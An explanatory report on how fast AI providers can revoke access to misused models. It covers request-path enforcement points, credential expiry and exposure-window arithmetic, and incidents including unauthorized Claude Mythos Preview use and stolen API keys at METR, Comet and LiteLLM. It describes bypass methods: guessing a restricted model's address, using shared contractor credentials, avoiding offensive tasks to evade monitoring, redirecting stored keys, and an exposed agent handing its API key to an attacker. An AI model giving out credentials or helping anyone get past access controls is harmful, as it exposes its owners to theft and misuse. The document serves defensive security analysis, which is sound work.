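# Revoking access to a leaked AI model: what determines how fast a provider can cut off misuse

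## What it means to revoke access to a model, and how the delay is measured

Most people use a large AI model without having a copy of it. The model runs on servers owned by the company that made it or by a cloud provider, and the customer's software sends it requests over the internet. Revoking access means withdrawing permission to send those requests before that permission expires, so that the servers refuse the next request.

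Providers routinely revoke access, for example when a customer stops paying. Revocation becomes urgent when the model is restricted. Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its offensive cyber capabilities, The Next Web reported. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also served the model, but only to "an initial allow-list of organizations", according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). An allow-list protects a model only to the extent that the provider can detect and cut off people who gain access without being on it.

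### Three kinds of leak

People speak of a "leaked model" in three situations, and the remedies differ a good deal.

In the simplest case, somebody without permission sends requests to the provider's own servers, usually with a stolen or borrowed credential, which is any secret or signed object that proves to a system who is asking. The provider controls every machine involved, so it can disable the credential, close the account behind it, or leave the account open and remove its access to that one model. OpenAI says that after a bannable offense it may disable the account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

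The same misuse can also come through a contractor, a cloud platform or a reseller, as in the Mythos case. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of users in a private Discord chat gained access to the model on the day it was announced, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. The reports describe use of a running model, not theft of one, so access can still be revoked. But the provider may not be able to block only the people misusing the model. It may know only the contractor's account, and closing that also cuts off the contractor's honest staff.

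A provider cannot revoke access to stolen weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model on their own hardware, so the thief's requests never reach the provider. The provider can revoke the logins that the thief used to get the files, which helps prevent a second theft.

### The path of one request

An enforcement point is a place in a request's path where software checks permission and can reject the request. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes it from a "decision point", which determines whether the request should be allowed. Revocation changes the decision, but it does not affect an intruder until an enforcement point has the new decision.

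Suppose a security firm's software sends a question to a restricted model. In Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, each check has its own error code, which makes the stages easy to tell apart. Services differ in the order, but the path runs roughly like this:

1. The request arrives at the network edge. In front of Anthropic's servers stands Cloudflare, a network company, which rejects an ordinary message larger than 128 megabytes before it gets any further. That test concerns size and has nothing to do with who is asking. Customers can add a test that does, by limiting the network addresses from which their keys work.
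2. The key check comes next. The software has attached an API key, a long secret string that identifies the customer. A malformed, expired or revoked key produces error 401. This is the enforcement point that people usually have in mind when they talk of killing a key.
3. The account check covers the customer behind the key. Billing trouble gives error 402, and an organization that has exceeded its usage limits gets a 429.
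4. At the entitlement check, the system looks up whether this customer may use this particular model. If not, the answer is error 403.
5. The model server does the work, and even here software can refuse. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose Anthropic model of June 2026, runs with classifiers that screen for dangerous cyber and biology content. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* describes them as able to block a request before the model starts or partway through its answer.

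At the last stage, counting error codes in the logs won't reliably show who got an answer. A classifier refusal on Fable 5 returns status code 200, which means success, with the refusal inside the response. Anthropic also warns that a streamed answer can fail after the server has already reported success.

What can be revoked differs by stage. Disabling one key leaves the same person's other keys active. Removing the person can disable those too, depending on the type of key. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, keys tied to a user or a service account stop working when that identity leaves the organization, but an older type is tied only to a workspace. These older keys keep working after their creator leaves, until they expire or someone disables them or archives the workspace.

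The narrowest way to revoke access is to remove the customer's entitlement to the restricted model, which lets their ordinary work continue. OpenAI's program for cybersecurity models has quite fine-grained entitlements. *Cybersecurity checks* says that an approval covers one person or service, in one organization and project, for one model and one product. An outsider can't use the model just by knowing its name.

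Some credentials also expire on their own. An API key usually works until someone disables it, although Anthropic lets customers choose a lifetime when they create one, from three hours up to "Never". An access token has a built-in time limit. The tokens in Anthropic's Workload Identity Federation last minutes, and those that Anthropic issues to iPhone and Mac apps last an hour. Expiry limits the damage from a stolen token even if nobody notices the theft, unless the intruder also holds the longer-lived secret that the software uses to get tokens and can request new ones.

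### When someone else serves the model

All five stages above belong to one company or its direct suppliers. Customers can also reach Claude through AWS, under either of two similar-sounding arrangements that divide control very differently. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares them.

| Route | Who checks identity | Who runs the model | Who sets usage limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
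| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS, which forwards a signed token to Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |

On Bedrock, AWS runs the models for their makers. AWS's *Data protection* describes how AWS copies the software that runs the models into its own accounts, with one account per model maker in each region. The makers cannot access those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. A maker that wants to cut off one Bedrock customer therefore has to work through AWS, and may also need AWS to tell it about the problem.

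Data-sharing terms can restore some of that visibility. Fable 5 customers on Bedrock have to opt in to sharing data with the model's provider because, as AWS explained at the launch, some patterns of misuse do not show in a single exchange. However, AWS's *Data retention*, which covers its European cloud, calls that sharing mode "legacy" and describes another in which AWS staff review the data and the model's provider sees nothing.

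Each route has its own credentials too. According to AWS, neither keys from Anthropic's ordinary console nor Bedrock keys work on Claude Platform on AWS. This limits what a thief can do with one key, but it also means that a provider must disable two keys to cut off someone who has access by two routes. For Fable 5 on Bedrock alone, AWS lists two endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests) and 33 regions.

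Bedrock also splits permission into separate parts. A status query described in AWS's *Request access to models* reports agreement, authorization, entitlement and region separately. Deleting the agreement does not end access, because the next call to the model creates the agreement again. AWS tells customers to add a policy that explicitly denies use of the model.

A company can add another layer by putting a gateway in front of its model providers. A gateway is a program that takes requests from many users, checks them against its own keys, and forwards them under the company's account. The provider sees only one customer, though there may be thousands of people behind the account, and if it revokes the account's access, they all lose service.

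The usual fix is to give each end user an identifier, scrambled so that it doesn't reveal their name. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that forwards this identifier to the model's provider even when the request passes through another company's cloud. For its cyber models, OpenAI may suspend only the user in question, after human review and warnings, if the identifier is included, but otherwise the whole organization may temporarily lose access. The scheme depends on the reseller to send a stable identifier and, as OpenAI points out, to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

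### When the check itself breaks

Every enforcement point has to check requests against some source of information, typically a database of valid keys, which can go down. When a system cannot complete the check, it either refuses the request (failing closed) or lets it through (failing open). MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, lists failing open as a design flaw and gives the usual motive as a wish to "fail functional" and save on administration and support.

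LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, can either allow or refuse requests when it cannot check a key. LiteLLM's *Production Best Practices* describes an optional setting that lets requests through when the gateway cannot reach its key database, under a restricted identity that never has administrator rights. If the database answers but the query fails, the gateway refuses the request. LiteLLM tells operators to use the setting only on private networks that cannot be reached from the public internet. This is sound advice, because with the setting on, the gateway may treat a revoked key the same as a valid one until the outage ends.

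Caching causes a milder version of the problem. LiteLLM caches recently checked keys, for 60 seconds by default, so that it doesn't have to query the database for every request. During an outage, those keys keep working until their cache entries expire. A delay of a minute is tolerable, but the same design would not be if the cache lasted a day.

### The exposure window

The whole time from the first unauthorized use to the confirmed cut-off is the exposure window. It is a sum:

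exposure window = detection delay + decision delay + propagation delay

Detection delay runs from the first unauthorized use until someone able to act learns of it. Decision delay runs from then until someone has identified the credential or account and ordered the cut-off. Propagation delay runs from that order until every enforcement point refuses requests from that credential or account and running jobs have stopped.

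An invented case shows how the delays add up. On Monday at 09:00, a contractor's employee shares two keys in a private chat, one for the provider's own API and one for a cloud platform, and a stranger starts using both. On Wednesday at 21:00, 60 hours later, an analyst at the provider notices traffic from an odd network. The analyst has to work out who owns the keys and whether the contractor is running a legitimate test, then wake a manager who can approve cutting off access. The order goes out on Thursday at 06:00, nine hours after the analyst noticed the traffic. The provider's own API rejects the first key within a minute, but the cloud platform's staff don't disable the second until 08:00, and a large batch of questions the stranger had already submitted runs until 09:00. Propagation therefore takes three hours, and the exposure window is 60 + 9 + 3 = 72 hours.

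Making propagation instant would save three of those hours, while halving the detection delay would save thirty. The proportions are invented, but in any real incident it is worth checking which delay was longest before trying to speed up propagation. Propagation also lasts until the slowest route is cut off, so the quick response of the provider's own API did almost nothing to shorten it.

Published breach statistics usually give dwell time, a narrower measure that runs from compromise to detection and leaves out the time needed to contain the intruder. In the example, dwell time would be 60 hours if the first use happened at the same time as the compromise.

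A long decision delay can be deliberate. For GPT-5, OpenAI describes a process in which an organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests first gets an error and a warning email, and loses access only if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days (168 hours). That is more than twice the whole window in the example. Such a delay makes sense for a business with one bad customer among thousands, but it would give an intruder with a stolen key far too much time.

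### Steady harm and early harm

Hours are easy to count, but they are only a proxy for damage. They are a good proxy when someone uses a stolen key for free computing. If the thief runs up $200 an hour, each hour saved takes $200 off the bill, which comes to $14,400 for the 72-hour window and $7,200 for a 36-hour one.

Harm from a dangerous capability builds up differently, because the intruder may need to succeed only once. The expected harm is then the size of the loss multiplied by *P*(*t*), the chance that the intruder has succeeded by time *t*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success comes at random after six hours of access on average, so that *P*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/6). Success is almost certain after 72 hours and still 99.8% likely after 36, so halving the window barely reduces the expected harm. The provider would have to cut access within three hours to bring the chance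 down to 39%. Revocation also doesn't take back what the model has already given the intruder, such as an explanation of how to exploit a flaw it found in somebody's software.

Some dangerous uses are slow, however. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) model a novice with less than $30,000 who wants to cause large-scale harm, and count only attempts that take more than two weeks. They plot the chance of success against the time the novice spends. A novice who loses access after 72 hours would still have most of the work left to do, so revocation is useful even when it comes late.

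How much a ban helps depends on how hard it is for the banned user to regain access, which Clymer and colleagues propose to measure. A hired team tries to get harmful answers out of the model, and whenever the system would have banned a member, the developer adds time to that member's score. A separate team determines how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts. If they can do so in ten minutes, each ban adds ten minutes to the score.

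## Unauthorized users of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, mostly without human help. Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), even Anthropic engineers with no security training got working exploits overnight after asking the model to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

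Anthropic said it would not offer models of this class widely until it had better safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Two months later it still lacked them, and it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, to its knowledge, no other developer had them either. Anthropic therefore could not rely on the last stage of the request path, where software screens content, to stop dangerous requests. Safety depended heavily on the earlier stages, which determine who may send requests.

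### Who was allowed to use it

Anthropic gave out the model for defensive work through a program called Project Glasswing. The program began with eleven outside launch partners (including Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft) and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could reach the model through Anthropic's API or three cloud platforms. Some government bodies also had access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) names the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI standards center, while CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had reportedly not received the model.

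Fifty-odd organizations had access to the model. David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic also employs contractors to evaluate its models, and the reported leak came from the contractor side.

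### At least fourteen days

Bloomberg published *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) on April 21 at 21:41 UTC. An unnamed person told the reporter that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on April 7, the day of the announcement, and had used it regularly since. The person supported this claim with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026).

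The shortest exposure window consistent with the account is 14 days, or 336 hours, from April 7 to April 21. This may be a day or so too long, since the demonstration must have taken place before the article came out. On April 23 Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group still had access, but attributed this to Bloomberg, so it is not new evidence that access lasted until then.

It is not publicly known when or how the unauthorized access ended. Anthropic's statements in April gave no date, and no later report appears to have given one. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some authorized testers were still using Mythos Preview in June, so the model's retirement could not have ended the unauthorized access before then.

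Even so, it is fairly clear that detection was the longest delay. Anthropic gave Bloomberg a statement for the article, so it knew about the group by April 21 and perhaps a little earlier. If that was when it first learned of them, detection took nearly all of the 14 days. The decision and propagation delays are unknown, but together they would have to run past May 5 to exceed the detection delay. That seems unlikely, since the press had already reported the unauthorized access.

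Two weeks is not unusually long for a network break-in, where dwell time also tends to be days or weeks. But the way this access was detected was unusual. Hart (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* that a reporter uncovered it, not Anthropic. Someone who could use the model chose to show it to a journalist. An intruder who wanted to keep the access would not have done that, and we don't know how long such an intruder would have kept it.

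The previous section used a hypothetical intruder who needs six hours on average to succeed. The engineers' overnight exploits suggest that hours is the right order of magnitude for Mythos, and the group had access for fourteen nights. According to the anonymous source, the group did no cybersecurity work. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes simple tasks such as creating websites. If that is true, the harm was small because of what these people wanted to do, not because of revocation.

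### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said very little on the record. Its spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through "one of our third-party vendor environments", without naming the vendor. Nearly everything else in the coverage comes from Bloomberg's article, and much of that came from one person who feared reprisal. The other outlets that repeated the article's claims did not independently confirm them.

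| Statement | Origin | Evidence described in the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment | Anthropic | Its own statement |
| Nothing indicates that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's systems | Anthropic | None published |
| The group could use Mythos in April | Anonymous source | Screenshots and a live demonstration |
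| Access began on April 7 and continued regularly | Anonymous source | No dated record published |
| The group avoided cybersecurity tasks | Anonymous source | No usage record published |
| The group could use other unreleased Anthropic models | Anonymous source | None published |

The live demonstration is the strongest evidence, because it is hard to fake in front of a reporter who can choose what to ask. It shows that the access worked that day but gives little indication of when it started, and the 14-day figure depends on the start date. Anthropic could check that date against its logs but has not published a result.

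Anthropic's assurance about its own systems is compatible with two weeks of unauthorized use, because someone can use the model through a vendor's environment without anyone breaking into Anthropic. The assurance also leaves open whether Anthropic's servers should have refused the requests.

### A guessable location is not a permission check

The group used no novel hacking technique to get in, according to the accounts that followed Bloomberg's. The member who worked for the contractor already had working credentials. The group also knew how Anthropic had named its earlier models and where it had put them, and used that pattern to guess correctly where Mythos was. Some of that knowledge came from data that hackers took from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI systems. Tom's Hardware traces the Mercor break-in to LiteLLM, the gateway software.

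A working entitlement check blocks any account that lacks permission for the model, even if the user guesses correctly. Since the guess reportedly succeeded, there are two main possibilities. The contractor's account may have been entitled to Mythos, in which case the member only had to find a model the account could already use. Or the account may not have been entitled, and nothing on that route checked it against the allow-list.

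The coverage doesn't make clear which it was. The fact that the location had to be guessed is weak evidence of a missing check, because a contractor assigned to evaluate Mythos would normally have been given the location. It may also be that the firm had the assignment but this employee did not, in which case only the secrecy of the location kept the firm's unassigned employees from using Mythos.

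Keeping a model's address secret is a poor way to control access, because any naming scheme that helps legitimate customers find the next model will also help other people find it. Suppose, hypothetically, that someone who knows the naming pattern can narrow a new model's address to 200 candidates. At one attempt per second, they could try them all in three minutes and twenty seconds. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, which is too many to guess.

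An address is also nearly impossible to revoke, because a provider can't withdraw it from one person the way it can disable one person's key. The provider can only move the model to a new address that is harder to guess, and every legitimate partner then has to change its software. The move would not help for long if the intruder's credentials still worked and someone at the contractor passed on the new address.

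Hart argues that Anthropic should have anticipated this, because the Mercor breach was public before the company released Mythos. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher Hart interviewed, called the failure "entirely imaginable" and said the industry has dealt with this kind of failure for 20 years. The argument is persuasive even if Anthropic did not know exactly what the hackers had taken. A company that learns outsiders may hold details of its earlier models has good reason to assume they can predict the next model's address, and to test whether an account without permission is refused there.

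### What the provider could have seen

Olejnik also told Hart that Anthropic can "log and track model use". How much Anthropic could have learned from the logs depends on which signal it looked for.

The most useful check compares the accounts that called Mythos with the accounts that were allowed to. Only some fifty organizations and a few agencies and evaluators had access, so a program could easily run this check every hour. If the contractor's account was not on the allowed list, the check would have flagged its first successful request, and detection could have taken an hour instead of two weeks. If the account was on the list, the check would not have detected the misuse. Anthropic would then have needed to know which of the contractor's employees were assigned to the work, and to have each of them sign in under a separate identity.

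The network addresses the requests came from might have helped Anthropic detect the misuse. A credential used in several cities at once is suspicious, as is a contractor's credential that suddenly appears on home internet connections. But Anthropic's phrase "through one of our third-party vendor environments" could mean that the group worked from inside the contractor's systems. In that case the addresses would have looked normal to Anthropic, and the contractor would have been better placed to notice who was logging in.

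Usage volume would probably have done little to reveal the group. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to partners who were scanning whole codebases. Its listed price after the credits was $125 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. If the group generated eight million tokens in its two weeks, that would have cost $1,000 at the listed price, or one hundred-thousandth of the credits. An alarm on total usage would miss such a small amount, but an alarm on usage by people not entitled to access would catch it, because their expected volume is zero.

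SiliconANGLE reported that the group avoided offensive tasks to evade detection. A monitor that looks only for attempted hacking would have missed this activity. Requests to build websites might have stood out among security partners, since the model was handed out for finding vulnerabilities. But in a contractor's environment the same requests could pass for work, because evaluators try a model on all sorts of tasks.

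Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), argued from the missed detection that Anthropic's restriction of Mythos probably had more to do with a shortage of computing capacity than with danger. If the model were as dangerous as Anthropic's marketing implied, he said, it would be "wildly irresponsible" not to have first-rate anomaly detection. That standard is fair, but his conclusion about capacity doesn't follow from it. Companies often fail to guard things they sincerely believe to be dangerous, so the missed detection is better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring than about its model.

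### The vendor's failure or the provider's

The contractor is arguably to blame, because it hired the employee, issued or managed the access, and could have noticed if people in a Discord chat were getting that access. A provider cannot supervise the staff of every firm it works with. Checking each person would not have stopped someone entitled to use Mythos from passing the access to friends, because the credential would have been valid and in the correct name. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Hart that no company is ever completely secure and that people are often the weakest link.

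Anthropic seems to bear more of the blame than The Next Web suggests in calling the incident a vendor security failure "as much as a model governance failure" and locating it in the gap between Anthropic's controls and the contractor's. The contractor may have failed to control its employee, but Anthropic decided which accounts could run Mythos, and only Anthropic (or a cloud platform acting for it) could refuse a request at the model. If the account had no entitlement to Mythos, most of the fault is Anthropic's. If the account was entitled as a whole, Anthropic had still given an environment access to its most restricted model without making sure that each user there needed it. The contractor looks mainly responsible only if the employee had a personal, justified entitlement and gave it to others.

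That last case remains possible, and different measures help against it. Summer Fowler, another of the IANS experts, recommends tight separation between vendors, short-lived credentials, and logs that record which model a person used and why. A credential that expires after an hour is much less convenient to share than one that works for months, although a willing insider can keep supplying new ones. Tying the credential to one work computer makes sharing even harder.

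Anthropic has since changed its rules for participants. It required the roughly 150 organizations added in June to meet its security requirements before they got access, and in October it moved existing Glasswing members into one tier of a larger program for security professionals. These changes apply to organizations that receive models for security work. But the unauthorized users in April reportedly got access through a firm that evaluates models for Anthropic, and Anthropic has not said publicly what it changed there.

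Checking entitlement for each person would also have made it easier to cut off the group once Bloomberg contacted Anthropic. A reporter protecting a source would not reveal the name on the credential, so Anthropic had to find it. If each evaluator had a separate identity, Anthropic could have searched for everyone who had used Mythos without being assigned to it, then disabled the group's one credential without interrupting the contractor's other evaluators. Disabling a shared account would have cut off those evaluators too. Removing only the account's entitlement to Mythos would have let them continue their other work, but if the source was right about the other unreleased models, the group would have kept access to those.

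## Stolen API keys at METR, a Gemini customer, Comet and LiteLLM

Much unauthorized AI use involves ordinary public models rather than restricted ones. Someone copies a customer's API key and runs the models at the customer's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, November 2026) describes hackers harvesting AI access tokens for this purpose. These thefts are less worrying than the Mythos case because the harm is mostly financial. But their victims have published more about timing than Anthropic has, and the charges on a stolen key show how fast the damage grew.

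### What an hour of stolen access costs

In February 2026 a thief used a stolen Google Cloud key belonging to a three-person software company in Mexico. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) dates the theft to between February 11 and 12 and reports large-scale use of Google's Gemini 3 Pro text and image services. The company normally paid about $180 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the thief ran up $82,314.44 in 48 hours, which is about $1,715 an hour.

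News coverage called this a 455-fold increase, but that figure compares two days' spending with a whole month's. Spread over 30 days, $180 is 25 cents an hour, so hourly spending rose nearly 7,000-fold, a very clear anomaly.

A month later, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had an API key stolen too. The attacker used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits (METR, 2026). That averages about $1,190 an hour. The $600,000 is the credits' commercial value, but METR paid nothing because the model's developer had supplied them for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

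The METR thief used less per hour on average than the Gemini thief but seven times as much in total, because the access lasted ten times as long. Neither victim has published an hourly record, so the real pace may have been quite uneven. Still, $1,200 to $1,700 an hour is a reasonable figure for what a determined thief can use with one key.

### Why METR did not notice for three weeks

The leak began on a researcher's personal AWS server, which ran AI agents behind a Google login. The dashboard was "vibe-coded" (mostly written by an AI), and a flaw in it silently disabled the login check, so anyone on the internet could reach the agents for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.

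The attacker then asked an agent for its API key, and the agent provided it. The attacker also installed an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the server remotely, to get back in later.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed the usage:

1. Its staff were used to huge volumes of traffic. Large evaluations, particularly of unreleased models, also produce a lot of odd error messages about rate limits, many of them spurious, so the staff had learned to ignore them.
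2. The internal usage dashboard did not show all users the data on rate-limited requests, even when the provider was turning requests away.
3. The credits were free, so no bill or budget put a ceiling on spending, and there was no way at the time to set a limit on a key of this kind.

The first reason is the most troubling, because it applies to any organization that tests models in bulk. In the Mythos case, a few people's use would also have gone unnoticed within the partners' enormous budgets. METR's losses were far larger and still looked normal. Comparing the usage with a list of planned experiments would have been a better check, since no experiment accounted for the thief's traffic.

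The separation of METR's API keys limited the harm more than the response did. The stolen key gave access only to public models. METR keeps its keys for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, behind internal barriers, and this researcher had no access to them.

METR's staff eventually recognized that the surge was not part of an evaluation and traced it to the personal server. They revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server, copied its disk for analysis, and replaced every credential on the server. They also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR alerted the AI company and kept it informed. Calif, a security consultancy, checked the findings and looked for signs of a wider break-in. METR's own review found nothing beyond the one stolen key.

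Stopping the server was as important as replacing the key, because the attacker could have used the SSH key to log in and take any new key stored there. METR says it acted "immediately" once it had found the server, but it doesn't say how long it took to find it. Disabling the key before tracing the leak would have stopped the misuse sooner, but it would also have stopped any legitimate experiments using the key.

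METR has since tightened its rules on putting credentials on machines it doesn't own, and researchers now need a security review before they publish an application. It also expanded its monitoring, worked to remove uninformative alerts, and added spending alerts "where possible", which suggests that some keys still lack them.

METR acted much more drastically in May, after a tip that hackers were targeting it and might be seeking access to frontier models. It turned off nearly all its public services, and its own staff's access to sensitive data, until it knew the scope of the attack. Turning off services for a few days is much easier for a research group than for a company whose customers depend on them.

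### What a spending limit would have done

The Mexican company had no hard limit on its Gemini spending. One of its developers complained that Google lacked "basic guardrails for catastrophic usage anomalies" and asked for spending caps on each service and a temporary freeze until someone had reviewed the spike.

According to Tom's Hardware, Google's consumer subscribers at the time paid a flat fee and had usage caps, developers using Google AI Studio could set quotas on requests per minute or per day, and Google Cloud customers could set budget alerts. These alerts notify customers when spending reaches a chosen amount.

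A quota limits losses only indirectly, because requests differ in price. A quota of 100 requests a day limits the loss to $10 a day if each request costs ten cents, but allows $100 if the thief can make requests that cost a dollar each. An alert doesn't limit losses unless someone reads it and acts.

The following table applies some invented settings to the real rate of $1,715 an hour. It assumes that the provider adds up spending instantly.

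| Control | When it takes effect | Cost after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | $82,314 |
| Alert at $500 that nobody reads for two days | After 17 minutes | $82,314 |
| Hard cap at $500 | After 17 minutes | $500 |
| Suspension when one hour costs more than a usual month | After 6 minutes | $180 |
| Throttle to ten times the usual hourly rate | At once | $120 |

Billing data can lag behind usage. A one-hour lag would add about $1,715 to the cost under the hard cap or the suspension rule. That would hurt a small company, but far less than the $82,314 that the developer said would bankrupt the business.

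A Google representative initially cited the company's "shared responsibility" model, under which customers must protect their own keys, and indicated that the charges would probably stand. Tech Newsday reported in early March that Google had not adjusted the bill. Charging victims for stolen usage weakens a provider's incentive to act quickly, because the provider loses less when it reacts slowly. Google did not leak the key, but only Google could see the spending as it happened and stop it.

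Suspension may have become faster since then. In October 2026 an intruder broke into a system at OpenCode, the maker of an AI programming tool. OpenCode's optional Console stores customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) relays one Reddit user's claim that a project was suspended after about €200 of unauthorized Google usage. If the claim is accurate, the loss was a tiny fraction of the Mexican company's, but one unverified post doesn't establish what Google now does for every customer. The programmer Willison (2026) was still calling for hard budget caps by default that month.

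A spending cap also has to be set at the AI provider to limit misuse of a stolen key. OpenCode's customers could set a budget in Console, but Console counts only requests that pass through its own gateway, and a thief who has copied the key sends requests directly to the provider. Deleting the key from Console doesn't stop the thief either, because the provider still accepts it. The customer has to revoke the key at the provider.

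Some customers will reasonably refuse a low spending cap. A company that normally spends $180 a month might launch a popular product and need a hundred times as much, and a hard cap would take the product offline when demand is highest. A default cap that the customer can raise after confirming their identity seems a fair compromise, since a thief with only the key cannot raise it.

Spending caps are nearly useless for a restricted model. At Mythos Preview's list price, an attacker could use four million output tokens before reaching a $500 cap, more than enough to look for a serious software flaw.

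### Whether the provider or the customer notices first

Comet, which makes Opik, a platform for testing and monitoring AI applications, learned of its breach when an AI provider saw unusual activity and alerted the company. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) retells Comet's disclosure.

Between October 24 and 26, 2026, an intruder used the API key of an inactive Comet account to enter several of the company's internal test workspaces. The account had no administrator rights, but the intruder used a flaw in the AI model settings of Comet's Opik software to get 29 keys that Comet used for OpenAI and Anthropic. Opik stores such keys because customers use one model to grade another's answers.

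Comet hasn't explained exactly how the intruder extracted the keys, but its fix strongly suggests a method. Opik hid stored keys from view but still used them to send requests. If someone could change the address for those requests without replacing the stored key, Opik would send the key to the new address, which could be the intruder's own server. Opik now requires users to re-enter the key whenever the address changes.

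Comet revoked the keys and removed the inactive account from every workspace. It has not published the time of the alert, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how long detection took. The whole break-in lasted about three days, compared with three weeks at METR, so detection took about three days at most.

Brinsa finds it telling that Comet, which sells visibility into AI systems, needed someone else to point out its breach. The criticism is only partly fair. The intruder could use the stolen keys to send requests straight to OpenAI or Anthropic, bypassing Opik just as stolen OpenCode keys bypassed Console, so Comet could not have seen those requests in its own product. But it could have noticed the changed settings and the odd outbound traffic, and it has since added monitoring for both.

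An AI provider sees every request made with a key and can compare traffic across customers. This helps it spot suspicious patterns, such as one network address suddenly using ten keys, even when the volume on each key is ordinary. Unlike a three-person company, the provider also has staff on duty at night.

The provider doesn't know the customer's plans. METR's provider could presumably see the same surge that METR overlooked, but METR mentions no warning from it. A surge from an organization that regularly tests models in bulk would look like ordinary heavy use. METR could recognize that the traffic wasn't its own because its staff knew which evaluations they were running.

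The customer is also better placed to find every stolen key. An alert from one provider covers only that provider's keys, and Comet had to revoke keys at two providers. The same is true of a breach at Braintrust, another company whose product monitors AI applications and stores its customers' model keys. Those customers could each check their own bill, but only Braintrust knew whose keys it stored. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Braintrust discovered suspicious activity on May 4, 2026, and locked the affected AWS account. Braintrust said the incident had affected one customer, and SecurityWeek wrote that three others had reported suspicious spikes in AI usage.

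### LiteLLM removed the file but not the key

LiteLLM, which makes the gateway software of the same name, discovered a leaked key almost immediately, but it was still used in a serious attack on the company more than four months later. The company's root-cause analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), is unusually frank.

On May 27, 2026, someone at the company published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. It contained the master key to an internal platform on which LiteLLM ran AI agents. Staff quickly spotted the mistake, overwrote the published version and listed the exposed keys to revoke, but they never revoked the master key.

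An attacker used the key on October 10, after 136 days. Removing the file had prevented more people from finding the key there, but it did nothing about copies that people had already made. The company had detected the leak and decided how to respond long before the first known misuse. Revoking the key would have taken minutes, and sending a request with the old key would have shown that the platform still accepted it.

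The master key led the attacker to other credentials, though it was not itself a key to an AI provider. On the agent platform, the attacker found a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave full access to all its repositories. GitHub did not require a second login factor, because it treats tokens of this type as having already passed that check. The attacker used the token to steal more credentials, including two engineers' tokens, and searched mainly for keys to AI models.

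On October 21 the attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM's software that stole credentials from the computers of people who installed it. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to get fixes out faster, so the attacker could use one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Even if the rule had still been in place, the owner's token might have been enough to remove it.

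The times for that morning are public, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:40 | The malicious version appears in LiteLLM's public registries |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of it |
| By 13:23 | PyPI, the main catalog of Python software, no longer offers it |
| By 14:20 | LiteLLM removes the copies in its Docker registry |

Detection took about 80 minutes. The company then needed about 25 minutes to stop distribution through PyPI. Docker took another hour because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. A second person in a different time zone with the right password would have saved most of that hour.

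LiteLLM did not know which credentials the attacker had, so it removed every member from its GitHub organization, leaving one account it could trust, and began revoking every token on its internal systems and with its vendors. Five months earlier, it would have needed to revoke only the keys in one file.

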